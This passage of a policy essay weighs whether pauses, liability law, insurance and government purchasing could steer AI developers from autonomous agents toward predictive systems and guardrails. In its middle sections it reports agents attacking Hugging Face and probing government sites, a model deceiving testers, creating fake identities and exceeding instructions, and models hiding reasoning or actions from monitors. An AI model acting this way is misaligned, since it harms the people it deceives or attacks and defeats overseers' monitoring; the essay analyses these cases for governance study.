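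OpenAI paused training in July and again in late September, which slowed its future products but left existing ones on sale. The second pause lasted about a week, with training resuming on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At its 2025 rate, OpenAI spends about $650 million a week in total, but the pause must have cost much less because the company kept selling its models and could use the idle computers for other work.

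The White House wasn't forcing OpenAI to pause training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but that President Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes." OpenAI more likely paused to protect its reputation and because it couldn't be sure of keeping its models inside its own systems.

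Anthropic's delay could cost more. On November 30 the company put off its next frontier model by six weeks to improve safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. If the new model would have raised Anthropic's sales by 10 percent (an invented figure) from their third-quarter pace of $67 billion a year, the six-week delay would cost about $770 million in sales.

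Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose on the news. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a rise of just a tenth of a percent adds $1.5 billion, about twice that cost. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay, though they may have had other reasons to buy that day, or may have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model was. Nolan also noted that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, so it had a reputation to repair.

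In the most striking case, OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had been too deceptive in testing (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI therefore turned down an agent expected to be more capable because it behaved worse, which is close to the choice Bengio wants companies to make.

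No law required OpenAI to scrap Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision seemingly unilateral and credited OpenAI for it. OpenAI announced it a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected cynics to call the decision a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

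There was also a commercial case for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, since few businesses want a model that lies and exceeds its instructions. In practice, scrapping it was more like a delay of several weeks. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and the research group Epoch AI had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, when it published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

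### Weaker promises to pause

Companies were becoming more willing to pause but less willing to commit to it in advance. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

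A company that promises to pause only when its rivals do is protected from losing customers to a less careful rival. But if two companies make this promise about each other, both can keep racing without breaking it.

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy matters most because the company has long presented the policy as an example for others. The policy describes the safeguards Anthropic intends to have in place as its models become more capable. The index's reviewers urged the company to reverse what they called the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0.

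Anthropic still sets itself public goals, and it has met at least one of them early. In February it promised to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by January 1, 2027, and said the method would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on October 6. Anthropic also archives old goals when it changes them, so outsiders can see what it once promised. It deserves credit for this, but meeting the goal took research time and didn't reduce sales, and a promise to stop training is much harder to keep.

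Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the index's reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release new systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic later did better, each holding back a model within five months of the index, though weaker pledges left the decision largely to them. A company with that much discretion may still choose to be careful, but nobody else, including its rivals, can count on it.

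### After the July break-in

The attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents. OpenAI reviewed what its agents had done and, by late October, had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to Reuters. Some of the incidents involved government websites or data. Jackson wrote that OpenAI had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

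Soon after the July attack, OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report, as Fortune (2026) reported. It made more practical changes during the September pause, when it tightened its security and barred internet access during training. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed.

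Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they hadn't verified this. Hidden actions matter for LawZero too, because even a perfectly honest guardrail can't block actions that are hidden from it.

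All of these changes affect how OpenAI contains and monitors its agents but leave unchanged what training rewards them for, which Bengio considers the source of the problem. OpenAI's response to the incidents suggests that a company will adopt better checks on agents (level two) more readily than a new way of making them (level three). That may be partly because checks were available immediately and Bengio's alternative wasn't.

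The companies also kept releasing agents. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after it disclosed the July attack, and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Companies seem to find it easier to hold back a new agent than to recall one that customers are already using. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, Astra had carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and more often than previous OpenAI models had. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but Jackson quoted the institute's Robert Kirk as saying that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

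### Models that employees think are too dangerous to sell

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Internal tests had shown that these models were difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

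OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is a narrower step than ceasing to train or use them.

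The employees' doubts give the companies a new commercial reason to want a guardrail. In the earlier invented example, a guardrail on agents that brought in $10 billion a year left the company $500 million worse off only because it could have sold the agents without one. If the company can't sell them without a guardrail, the same guardrail adds $9.5 billion a year in revenue after running costs. But it would have to handle the most capable agents in existence, and LawZero's first version may not be able to.

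The companies could also keep their strongest models for themselves. Mills reported that people inside and outside the companies were debating this, and that some favored giving outsiders limited access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Customers might then receive only answers, much as they would from Scientist AI, but an agent inside the company could still be doing the work. These models are clearly useful to the companies, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

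### Whether any company has given up agents

No frontier developer appears to have stopped selling agents or replaced them with a system that only makes predictions. The delays so far have lasted weeks, and the limits have mostly affected particular customers or abilities. Companies accepted them under varying pressure from governments, critics and the risk of lawsuits, but apparently no law required them. This is reasonably good evidence that a company might voluntarily adopt a guardrail. It is weaker evidence that one would adopt an agent built on the predictor, because no company has yet changed its basic training method for safety at a known cost.

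The closest precedent for level four may be the companies' former bans on military uses of their AI, since refusing military work means giving up a line of business. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once had such bans. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed them and began seeking defense partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing. They did so even though refusing military customers was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up agents would be. Anthropic has, however, kept narrower limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

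## Whether liability and insurance would make agents too expensive

Frontier developers have voluntarily delayed agents but not given them up. They might reconsider if they had to pay for the harm agents did. Liability and insurance raise the cost of agents without forbidding them. That cost could make a guardrail worth buying, but it is much less likely to make a company abandon agents, mainly because no company could pay for the worst harm an agent might do.

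### Harm from an agent and harm from advice

Suppose two chemical plants each need to know whether the water in a tank is clean enough to drain into a river. At one, an AI agent tests the water, concludes that it is clean and opens the valve. At the other, Scientist AI estimates a 3 percent chance that the water is toxic, and a manager opens the valve. The water in both tanks turns out to be toxic, and people downstream get sick.

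Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the victims must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this made them ill. The agent's developer is an obvious target because its product opened the valve, though the plant may share the blame for giving it access. If the manager knowingly took the risk instead, a court would probably put most of the blame on the plant. The victims would also struggle to show that the 3 percent estimate was careless, since about 3 in every 100 tanks given that estimate would be toxic even if the system were perfectly calibrated.

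Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI too. People harmed by the agent would then not have to prove carelessness. The other victims might still lose if the court decided the danger came from the manager's choice.

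Product liability covers harm from defective products. In American lawsuits over a product's design, the two sides often argue about whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design. A working guardrail from LawZero would help people harmed by an agent, because a developer that sold agents without it could no longer argue that no safer design existed. People harmed by a predictor's advice would have to find a fault in the predictor.

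Selling Scientist AI would probably expose a company to fewer claims than selling an agent for the same work. Part of that saving would come from moving risk to the customer, who may want a lower price in return. The developer would also be less protected if it knew that customers approved the system's recommendations without checking them.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company can be fully liable for a disaster and still not pay for most of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent earns $20 billion a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $5 trillion, or $50 billion a year, so the public would be better off without the agent. But if the company can pay only $500 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion a year. The company therefore expects to gain $15 billion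 a year, so it builds the agent.

This is the judgment-proof problem, which the legal economist Steven Shavell has analyzed. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of it, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Even a company worth more than $1 trillion could have this problem, because its shares would presumably collapse after a disaster, just when it needed the money.

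Weil points out in a Noema essay that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting bigger. In Weil's example, a precaution that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save the company nothing.

Even so, $5 billion a year is enough to pay for some precautions. The guardrail from the earlier example, which blocked 2 percent of an agent's paid work and cost $300 million to run, would cost this company $700 million a year. It would pay for itself if it cut the chance of disaster by 14 percent, from 1 percent to 0.86 percent. A better guardrail might cost $3 billion and halve the chance. It would prevent $25 billion of expected harm a year but save the company only $2.5 billion, so the company would choose the weaker one.

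Level four is even harder to reach. Even if predictions earned $8 billion a year with no risk, the company would prefer the $15 billion it expects from the agent.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making the company pay for a disaster before it happens. Courts would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation after smaller accidents that the company can afford to pay for.

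In the example, a disaster would leave $4.5 trillion in damage unpaid, or an expected $45 billion a year. If the agent also has a 10 percent chance each year of a near miss that does $1 billion of damage, a court could charge the company for that expected unpaid damage by awarding $450 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. The company's expected liability would rise to about $50 billion a year, and it would no longer build the agent.

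In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the accident is connected to the risk of disaster. A chatbot that insulted a customer would not justify a large award, but an agent that broke out of a test environment might, because the precautions that would have stopped it might also stop something much worse.

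American courts can't do this yet because, as Weil acknowledges in the same post, current law greatly limits punitive damages and requires victims to prove negligence. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that his proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, might violate the Constitution's Due Process Clause, and would change accident law far beyond AI. It also doubts that companies would learn much from the awards, because juries would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. In the example, raising the jury's estimate of the yearly chance from 0.1 percent to 2 percent would raise the award from $45 billion to $900 billion.

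Companies could also spend their money on preventing embarrassing small accidents without making a disaster less likely. Weil accepts this, so he wants the award to depend on the connection between the small accidents and the disaster. Bengio fears that ordinary training teaches agents to look obedient, which would make this problem worse, since a deceptive agent might cause no small accidents at all. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter disasters that come without warning. If near misses were as rare as the disaster itself, each would need punitive damages of $4.5 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either.

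In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should come first. He rejects three other scholars' view that it should mainly fill gaps until governments pass proper regulation.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can also make a company start paying for an agent's risks before any harm occurs, through a yearly premium. If the insurer bases the premium on risk, a safer agent costs less to insure. But a company has no reason to insure against harm that bankruptcy would spare it from paying for, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that the law has to require insurance.

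An insurer that covered the full $5 trillion would have to charge at least $50 billion a year, more than the agent earns. If the company still wanted to sell the agent, the better guardrail, which costs $3 billion, would cut its premium by $25 billion, giving the company a strong financial reason to buy it.

No private insurer could pay $5 trillion, though. If the law required only $1 trillion of cover, the premium would be about $10 billion. With the $5 billion the company itself risks losing, the total would be $15 billion, so it would still build the agent. It would decide against the agent only if the required cover exceeded $1.5 trillion.

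*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that governments cover what private insurers can't, and charge developers according to their risk. Governments already back insurance for terrorism and nuclear power, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) treats nuclear power as a precedent for AI. The scheme would probably produce fewer lawsuits than Weil's, but it depends on accurate prices, because a government that charged $5 billion to cover a $50 billion risk would be subsidizing agents.

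The two approaches can also be combined. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil was to present a framework there in February with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Whether this favored Scientist AI would depend on what lawmakers counted as dangerous. A predictor would need little insurance if they counted only the ability to act, but it might need as much as an agent if they counted knowledge of how to make a toxin.

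### What insurers are doing

AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim that results from using AI in any form.

Insurers worry partly that many claims could arrive together, as Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* explains. For example, an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 million claim, can expect to pay about $100 million a year if the accidents are unrelated. If all 10,000 customers use the same agent and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer would pay $10 billion in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. The average is the same, but only a very large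 insurer would survive the year it had to pay.

A business without insurance cover has to bear the losses itself, persuade the developer to bear them or find a safer product. The need for a safer product could help Scientist AI, but an exclusion like WR Berkley's would apply to predictors as well as agents. A predictor that many businesses relied on could also be wrong for all of them at once.

Insurers also worry about AI systems that aren't agents. One of the lawsuits that alarmed them came from Wolf River Electric, a solar company that sued Google over a false statement in an AI search summary. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* lists failures that businesses might want to insure against, including misdiagnoses, biased hiring and invented answers from customer service chatbots, all of which a non-agentic system can cause.

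The same article argues that insurers should encourage good risk management instead of excluding AI. That approach would suit LawZero's guardrail better. If a bank paid $1 million a year to insure its agents, and a guardrail reduced the expected claims by 30 percent, the insurer could offer a discount of up to about $300,000. The bank would then have a reason to demand the guardrail from whoever sold it the agents. Insurers would want claims data first, which LawZero can't provide until customers use its guardrail.

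If a government made insurance compulsory, though, exclusions could come close to banning agents.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union will soon make it easier to sue over some harm caused by AI agents. Its member countries have until December 9 to write an updated product liability directive into national law. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will then be liable for injuries the agent causes to people, even if the company wasn't at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The rules don't cover lost money. ActuIA contrasts them with the bank JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear the losses their AI agent causes.

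The directive will therefore matter more for an agent that controls medical equipment than for one that makes payments. It also affects companies other than frontier developers. A medical company that puts its own name on an agent built with someone else's model takes on the liability, so it has a reason to want a guardrail even if the model's developer doesn't.

The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and politicians are now arguing about whether to revive it. In October, the European Parliament's centrist parties, which usually work together, disagreed about new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A Green member argued that if a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we never call it innovative." Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando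 Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament. One open question is who should pay for harm done during testing, before a company sells anything. This question is a practical one because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing models without adequate safeguards. He is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which concerns harm to a whole community. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta states in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

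Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every five minutes. A court could instead count one violation for each misled user, and a million misled users would cost each entity $2.5 billion.

The other demands could be more serious. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint is about poor safeguards and monitoring, so a victory for Bonta would push OpenAI toward better checks on its agents (level two) rather than toward giving them up.

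Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They also use the Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include developing AGI and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

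If the plaintiffs won, the order would work much like a mandate for those five companies. But it might not favor Scientist AI, because a freeze on new advanced models could also stop a frontier developer from training a large predictor. The suit also quotes company leaders' warnings about AI as evidence against them, so executives who expect to be sued may speak less frankly.

### The table-saw brake

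A long dispute over table saws shows that the fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from adopting a safer design. American emergency rooms treat about 30,000 people a year for injuries from touching a table saw's blade. In 1999 the founders of SawStop invented a brake that stops the blade almost instantly when it detects skin against it. The brake leaves the saw able to do its job, as a guardrail does for an agent.

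SawStop began showing the brake to manufacturers in August 2000 and asked for 8 percent of each saw's wholesale price. Some manufacturers doubted the brake's reliability or disliked the cost. According to Patterson Belknap (2015), a law firm, others feared that if only some companies adopted it, people would sue the rest for selling an inherently unsafe product. Salon (2013) found the same fear in court records. SawStop couldn't persuade the manufacturers to adopt the brake, so it started making its own saws.

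SawStop and its rivals still dispute who was to blame. SawStop accused its rivals of agreeing on a boycott at a 2001 trade meeting, but it lost in 2018 because it had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018). The rivals say SawStop refused licenses to companies that wanted them, including Bosch and Ryobi in 2009, according to ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*. Bosch built a saw with its own version of the brake, but a US trade agency barred its import in 2017 for infringing two SawStop patents. By 2023, 23 companies were selling table saws in the United States. SawStop put the brake on all of its saws, and the Felder Group offered a similar system on one model that cost more than $25,000.

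The brake appears to save society far more than it costs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that the average small saw causes $3,503 in injury costs over its life, including pain, medical bills and lost work. The commission assumed that the brake would prevent 90 percent of this, or $3,153, and add between $285 and $700 to the price. Manufacturers would therefore have had a financial reason to install it if they had been paying for between 9 and 22 percent of the harm it could prevent, but they presumably expected to pay less.

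Injured users won some lawsuits, but more than a decade after the first award, most saws still had no brake. In that first case, a jury awarded $1.5 million against Ryobi, although the user had removed the blade guard and the jury found him 35 percent responsible. SawStop's Stephen Gass had testified that the brake would have cost Ryobi less than $150 per saw. An appeals court upheld the award in 2011, according to Abnormal Use's *First Circuit Upholds $1.5 Million Verdict Against Table Saw Manufacturer*. Ryobi won a similar trial the next year, but another appeals court reversed that verdict, according to Wheeler's *SawStop Table Saw Litigation* (2014).

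SawStop's founders had asked for a mandate in 2003. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed one in 2017 and again in 2023, when it expected the rule to bring net benefits of at least $1.28 billion a year but more than double the price of the cheapest saws. Opponents warned of a SawStop monopoly, and bills in California and Illinois had already stalled over the same objections, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. The commission withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said it would not pursue rules that reduced consumer choice or gave foreign competitors an unfair advantage, according to the commission's *CPSC Withdraws Rules That Are Outdated Fail to Advance Safety*.

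AI companies could be in a similar position once LawZero has a working guardrail. If a developer tested it, found that it worked and declined to use it, anyone its agents later harmed could use that decision as evidence. Some developers might avoid the problem by never testing it. But if one large company installed the guardrail, its rivals' lawyers would have a strong argument for doing the same. LawZero could encourage this by licensing the guardrail cheaply to everyone, which is easier for a nonprofit than it was for SawStop. Cheap licensing would also weaken the objection that requiring the guardrail would create a monopoly, if a government wanted to require it.

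Table saws mostly injure the people who chose to use them, so juries can blame the user. An AI agent can harm people who never accepted the risk, which should make developers easier to sue. But courts and regulators had decades of injury records to help them estimate the value of a safety brake on table saws, and no such records exist for the disasters that worry Bengio most.

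## Whether government buyers could create a market for non-agentic AI

Lawsuits and insurance make agents more expensive to sell. Governments could also make non-agentic AI more profitable by buying it, and developers would be legally free not to bid. But governments spend little on AI models compared with what frontier developers earn from other customers, and the US military wants AI systems with more autonomy.

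### How a buyer can shape a product

A government can write a technical requirement into its tender, the document that invites companies to bid. A tax agency might accept only agents that come with an independent guardrail. Or it might ask only for estimates of which tax returns are fraudulent and leave the audits to its staff.

A milder method is to prefer safer bids without excluding the others. Suppose the agency treats any bid with a guardrail as if it were 10 percent cheaper. A $10.5 million bid with a guardrail then counts as $9.45 million and beats a $10 million bid without one, so the agency pays an extra $500,000 for the guardrail.

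Neither method does much to bring about a product that doesn't exist yet. Governments can instead make an advance purchase commitment, a binding promise to buy a product if anyone makes it to a set standard. In the best-known case, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers got up to $7 a dose at first and agreed to charge poor countries no more than $3.50 later. Suitable vaccines were already well advanced in development, so the case is better evidence about producing a product in quantity than about inventing one.

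A government promise to buy Scientist AI would have to be large. If a full-size predictor cost $1 billion to develop and had a 30 percent chance of working (both invented figures), a company would want a promised profit of more than $3.3 billion before it tried. The government would also need to test whether the product qualified. It could check how many harmful actions a guardrail catches, but it would need the developer's training records to find out whether training had ever rewarded the predictor for the effects of its answers.

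In the two-company game, a company that adopts non-agentic AI alone gets 0, and government purchases would raise that payoff. Suppose governments offer business worth g to companies that adopt, split equally if both do. If the rival builds agents, a company gets g by adopting and 2 by building agents. If the rival adopts, it gets 3 + g/2 by adopting and 4 by building agents. Adopting is better in both cases if g is above 2, so both companies would adopt without any law against agents.

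A real company could make a special version for the government, an option the game leaves out. In the earlier invented example, the guardrail cost a company $500 million a year on agents that earned $10 billion. If the government bought a tenth of the agents' work, a guardrail on its share would cost about $50 million, and the company would have no reason to spend the other $450 million protecting everyone else. The government could instead refuse to buy from any company that sold unguarded agents to anyone. The company would agree only if the government's $1 billion of business brought in more than $500 million in profit.

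### What purchasing rules ask for

In the United States, the main purchasing rules come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to test AI systems before they buy and to keep testing them afterwards, with data the seller can't see. This would suit a predictor whose probabilities were accurate. The memorandum also tells agencies to favor AI developed and produced in the United States. That puts LawZero, a Canadian organization, at a disadvantage, but it would be less of a problem for an American developer that built LawZero's method into its own models.

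The memorandum doesn't limit an AI system's autonomy, and it doesn't require human approval of each action or an independent guardrail. The closest requirements are precautions for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. For these systems, a companion memorandum on how agencies use AI requires "suitable" human oversight, and a fail-safe where practicable. Before the agency starts using such a system, someone there who didn't work on it must also review an assessment of its effects, but this reviewer doesn't check every action as a guardrail would.

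These precautions don't favor non-agentic AI. A use can count as high-impact whether or not a person makes the final decision, so an agency might have the same duties for a predictor that estimates which benefit claims are fraudulent as for an agent that stops the payments. The purchasing memorandum also exempts national security systems, which include many of the uses where a mistake by an autonomous system would be most dangerous.

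The newest American rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies. It took effect on October 19 and covers agentic systems as well as chatbots, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that sellers must make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritize accuracy, and that the models must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Scientist AI is designed to do this. A seller must also tell the government within seven days if a major change weakens a model's guardrails. But the seller chooses the guardrails, so an ordinary agent with ordinary monitoring could qualify.

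The GSA had earlier wanted much more control over how it used AI. A draft from early 2026 would have given the government a license to use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the seller's safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The GSA retreated from that license in its June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still overrides any of the seller's terms that conflict with it.

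Other governments put more emphasis on human control. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes furthest, requiring a person to make the final decision when a federal decision could seriously affect someone. A predictor could easily be used under that rule. The European Union offers public buyers optional model contract clauses that require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Britain's AI Playbook advises civil servants to have meaningful human control at the right stages. None of the three governments appears to ask for an independent guardrail.

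### The size of government demand

The Defense Department's contract with Anthropic was worth $200 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day, so the whole contract equaled roughly 26 hours of sales. OpenAI, which got a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, would need about two days to earn that much.

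Government buyers had more influence when AI developers were smaller. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $1.2 billion, so $200 million would have been a sixth of it. If developers' sales keep growing faster than public budgets, a purchasing policy that might have changed their plans in 2025 will matter less each year.

The US government spends roughly $100 billion a year on all information technology. Replacing Anthropic's sales, which ran at $67 billion a year in the third quarter, would take two-thirds of that money. Even if only half of those sales depended on agents, replacing that half would take a third. Government purchases therefore couldn't persuade a leading developer to give up agents (level four). By contrast, the hypothetical guardrail's $500 million cost is half a percent of the same budget.

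No frontier developer seems to depend on governments to buy its AI. SpaceX may be the most exposed to government pressure, since governments buy many of its rocket launches and could use that business to influence its AI division. Public buyers have more influence over companies that build products on other companies' models. Palantir, for example, earned more than half of its 2024 revenue from governments. Such a company could put a guardrail between a developer's agent and a government database without waiting for the developer to offer one.

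### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Governments may also use their buying power against safety limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court's account. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, but the company refused.

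On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. According to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, the Pentagon wanted to stop all military suppliers from doing business with Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the government also ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

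Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't suggest a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

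On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. But even a complete victory wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon kept moving away from the company after losing in California.

The Washington ruling could be a problem for guardrails. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, explains that the majority required no bad motive. The majority read "deny," a word in the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, to mean simply "to decline to grant or allow." A guardrail does this whenever it blocks an action. If the seller set the guardrail's risk limit, the department might call the guardrail a risk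 on the same reasoning. The department would have less cause to object if it could set the limit itself, but it could then set the limit very high. A predictor that can't act at all might cause less trouble, because the seller wouldn't be withholding anything the product could do.

The dispute is a warning to any company that hopes to win military business by restricting autonomy, but it also shows how little a large developer may need that business. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits in February and went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Court orders limited the damage, and the outcome might have been worse if the ban on dealing with military suppliers had taken full effect. Still, a company that can afford to turn down the Pentagon could presumably also turn down a health ministry that wanted stricter limits.

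### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, five days after the appeals court ruled, Hegseth announced a new military command devoted to autonomous weapons and robots. It will advance these systems across all the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Under a November 30 memo, the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo directs officials to talk to Congress by the end of December about giving the command its own purchasing powers. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

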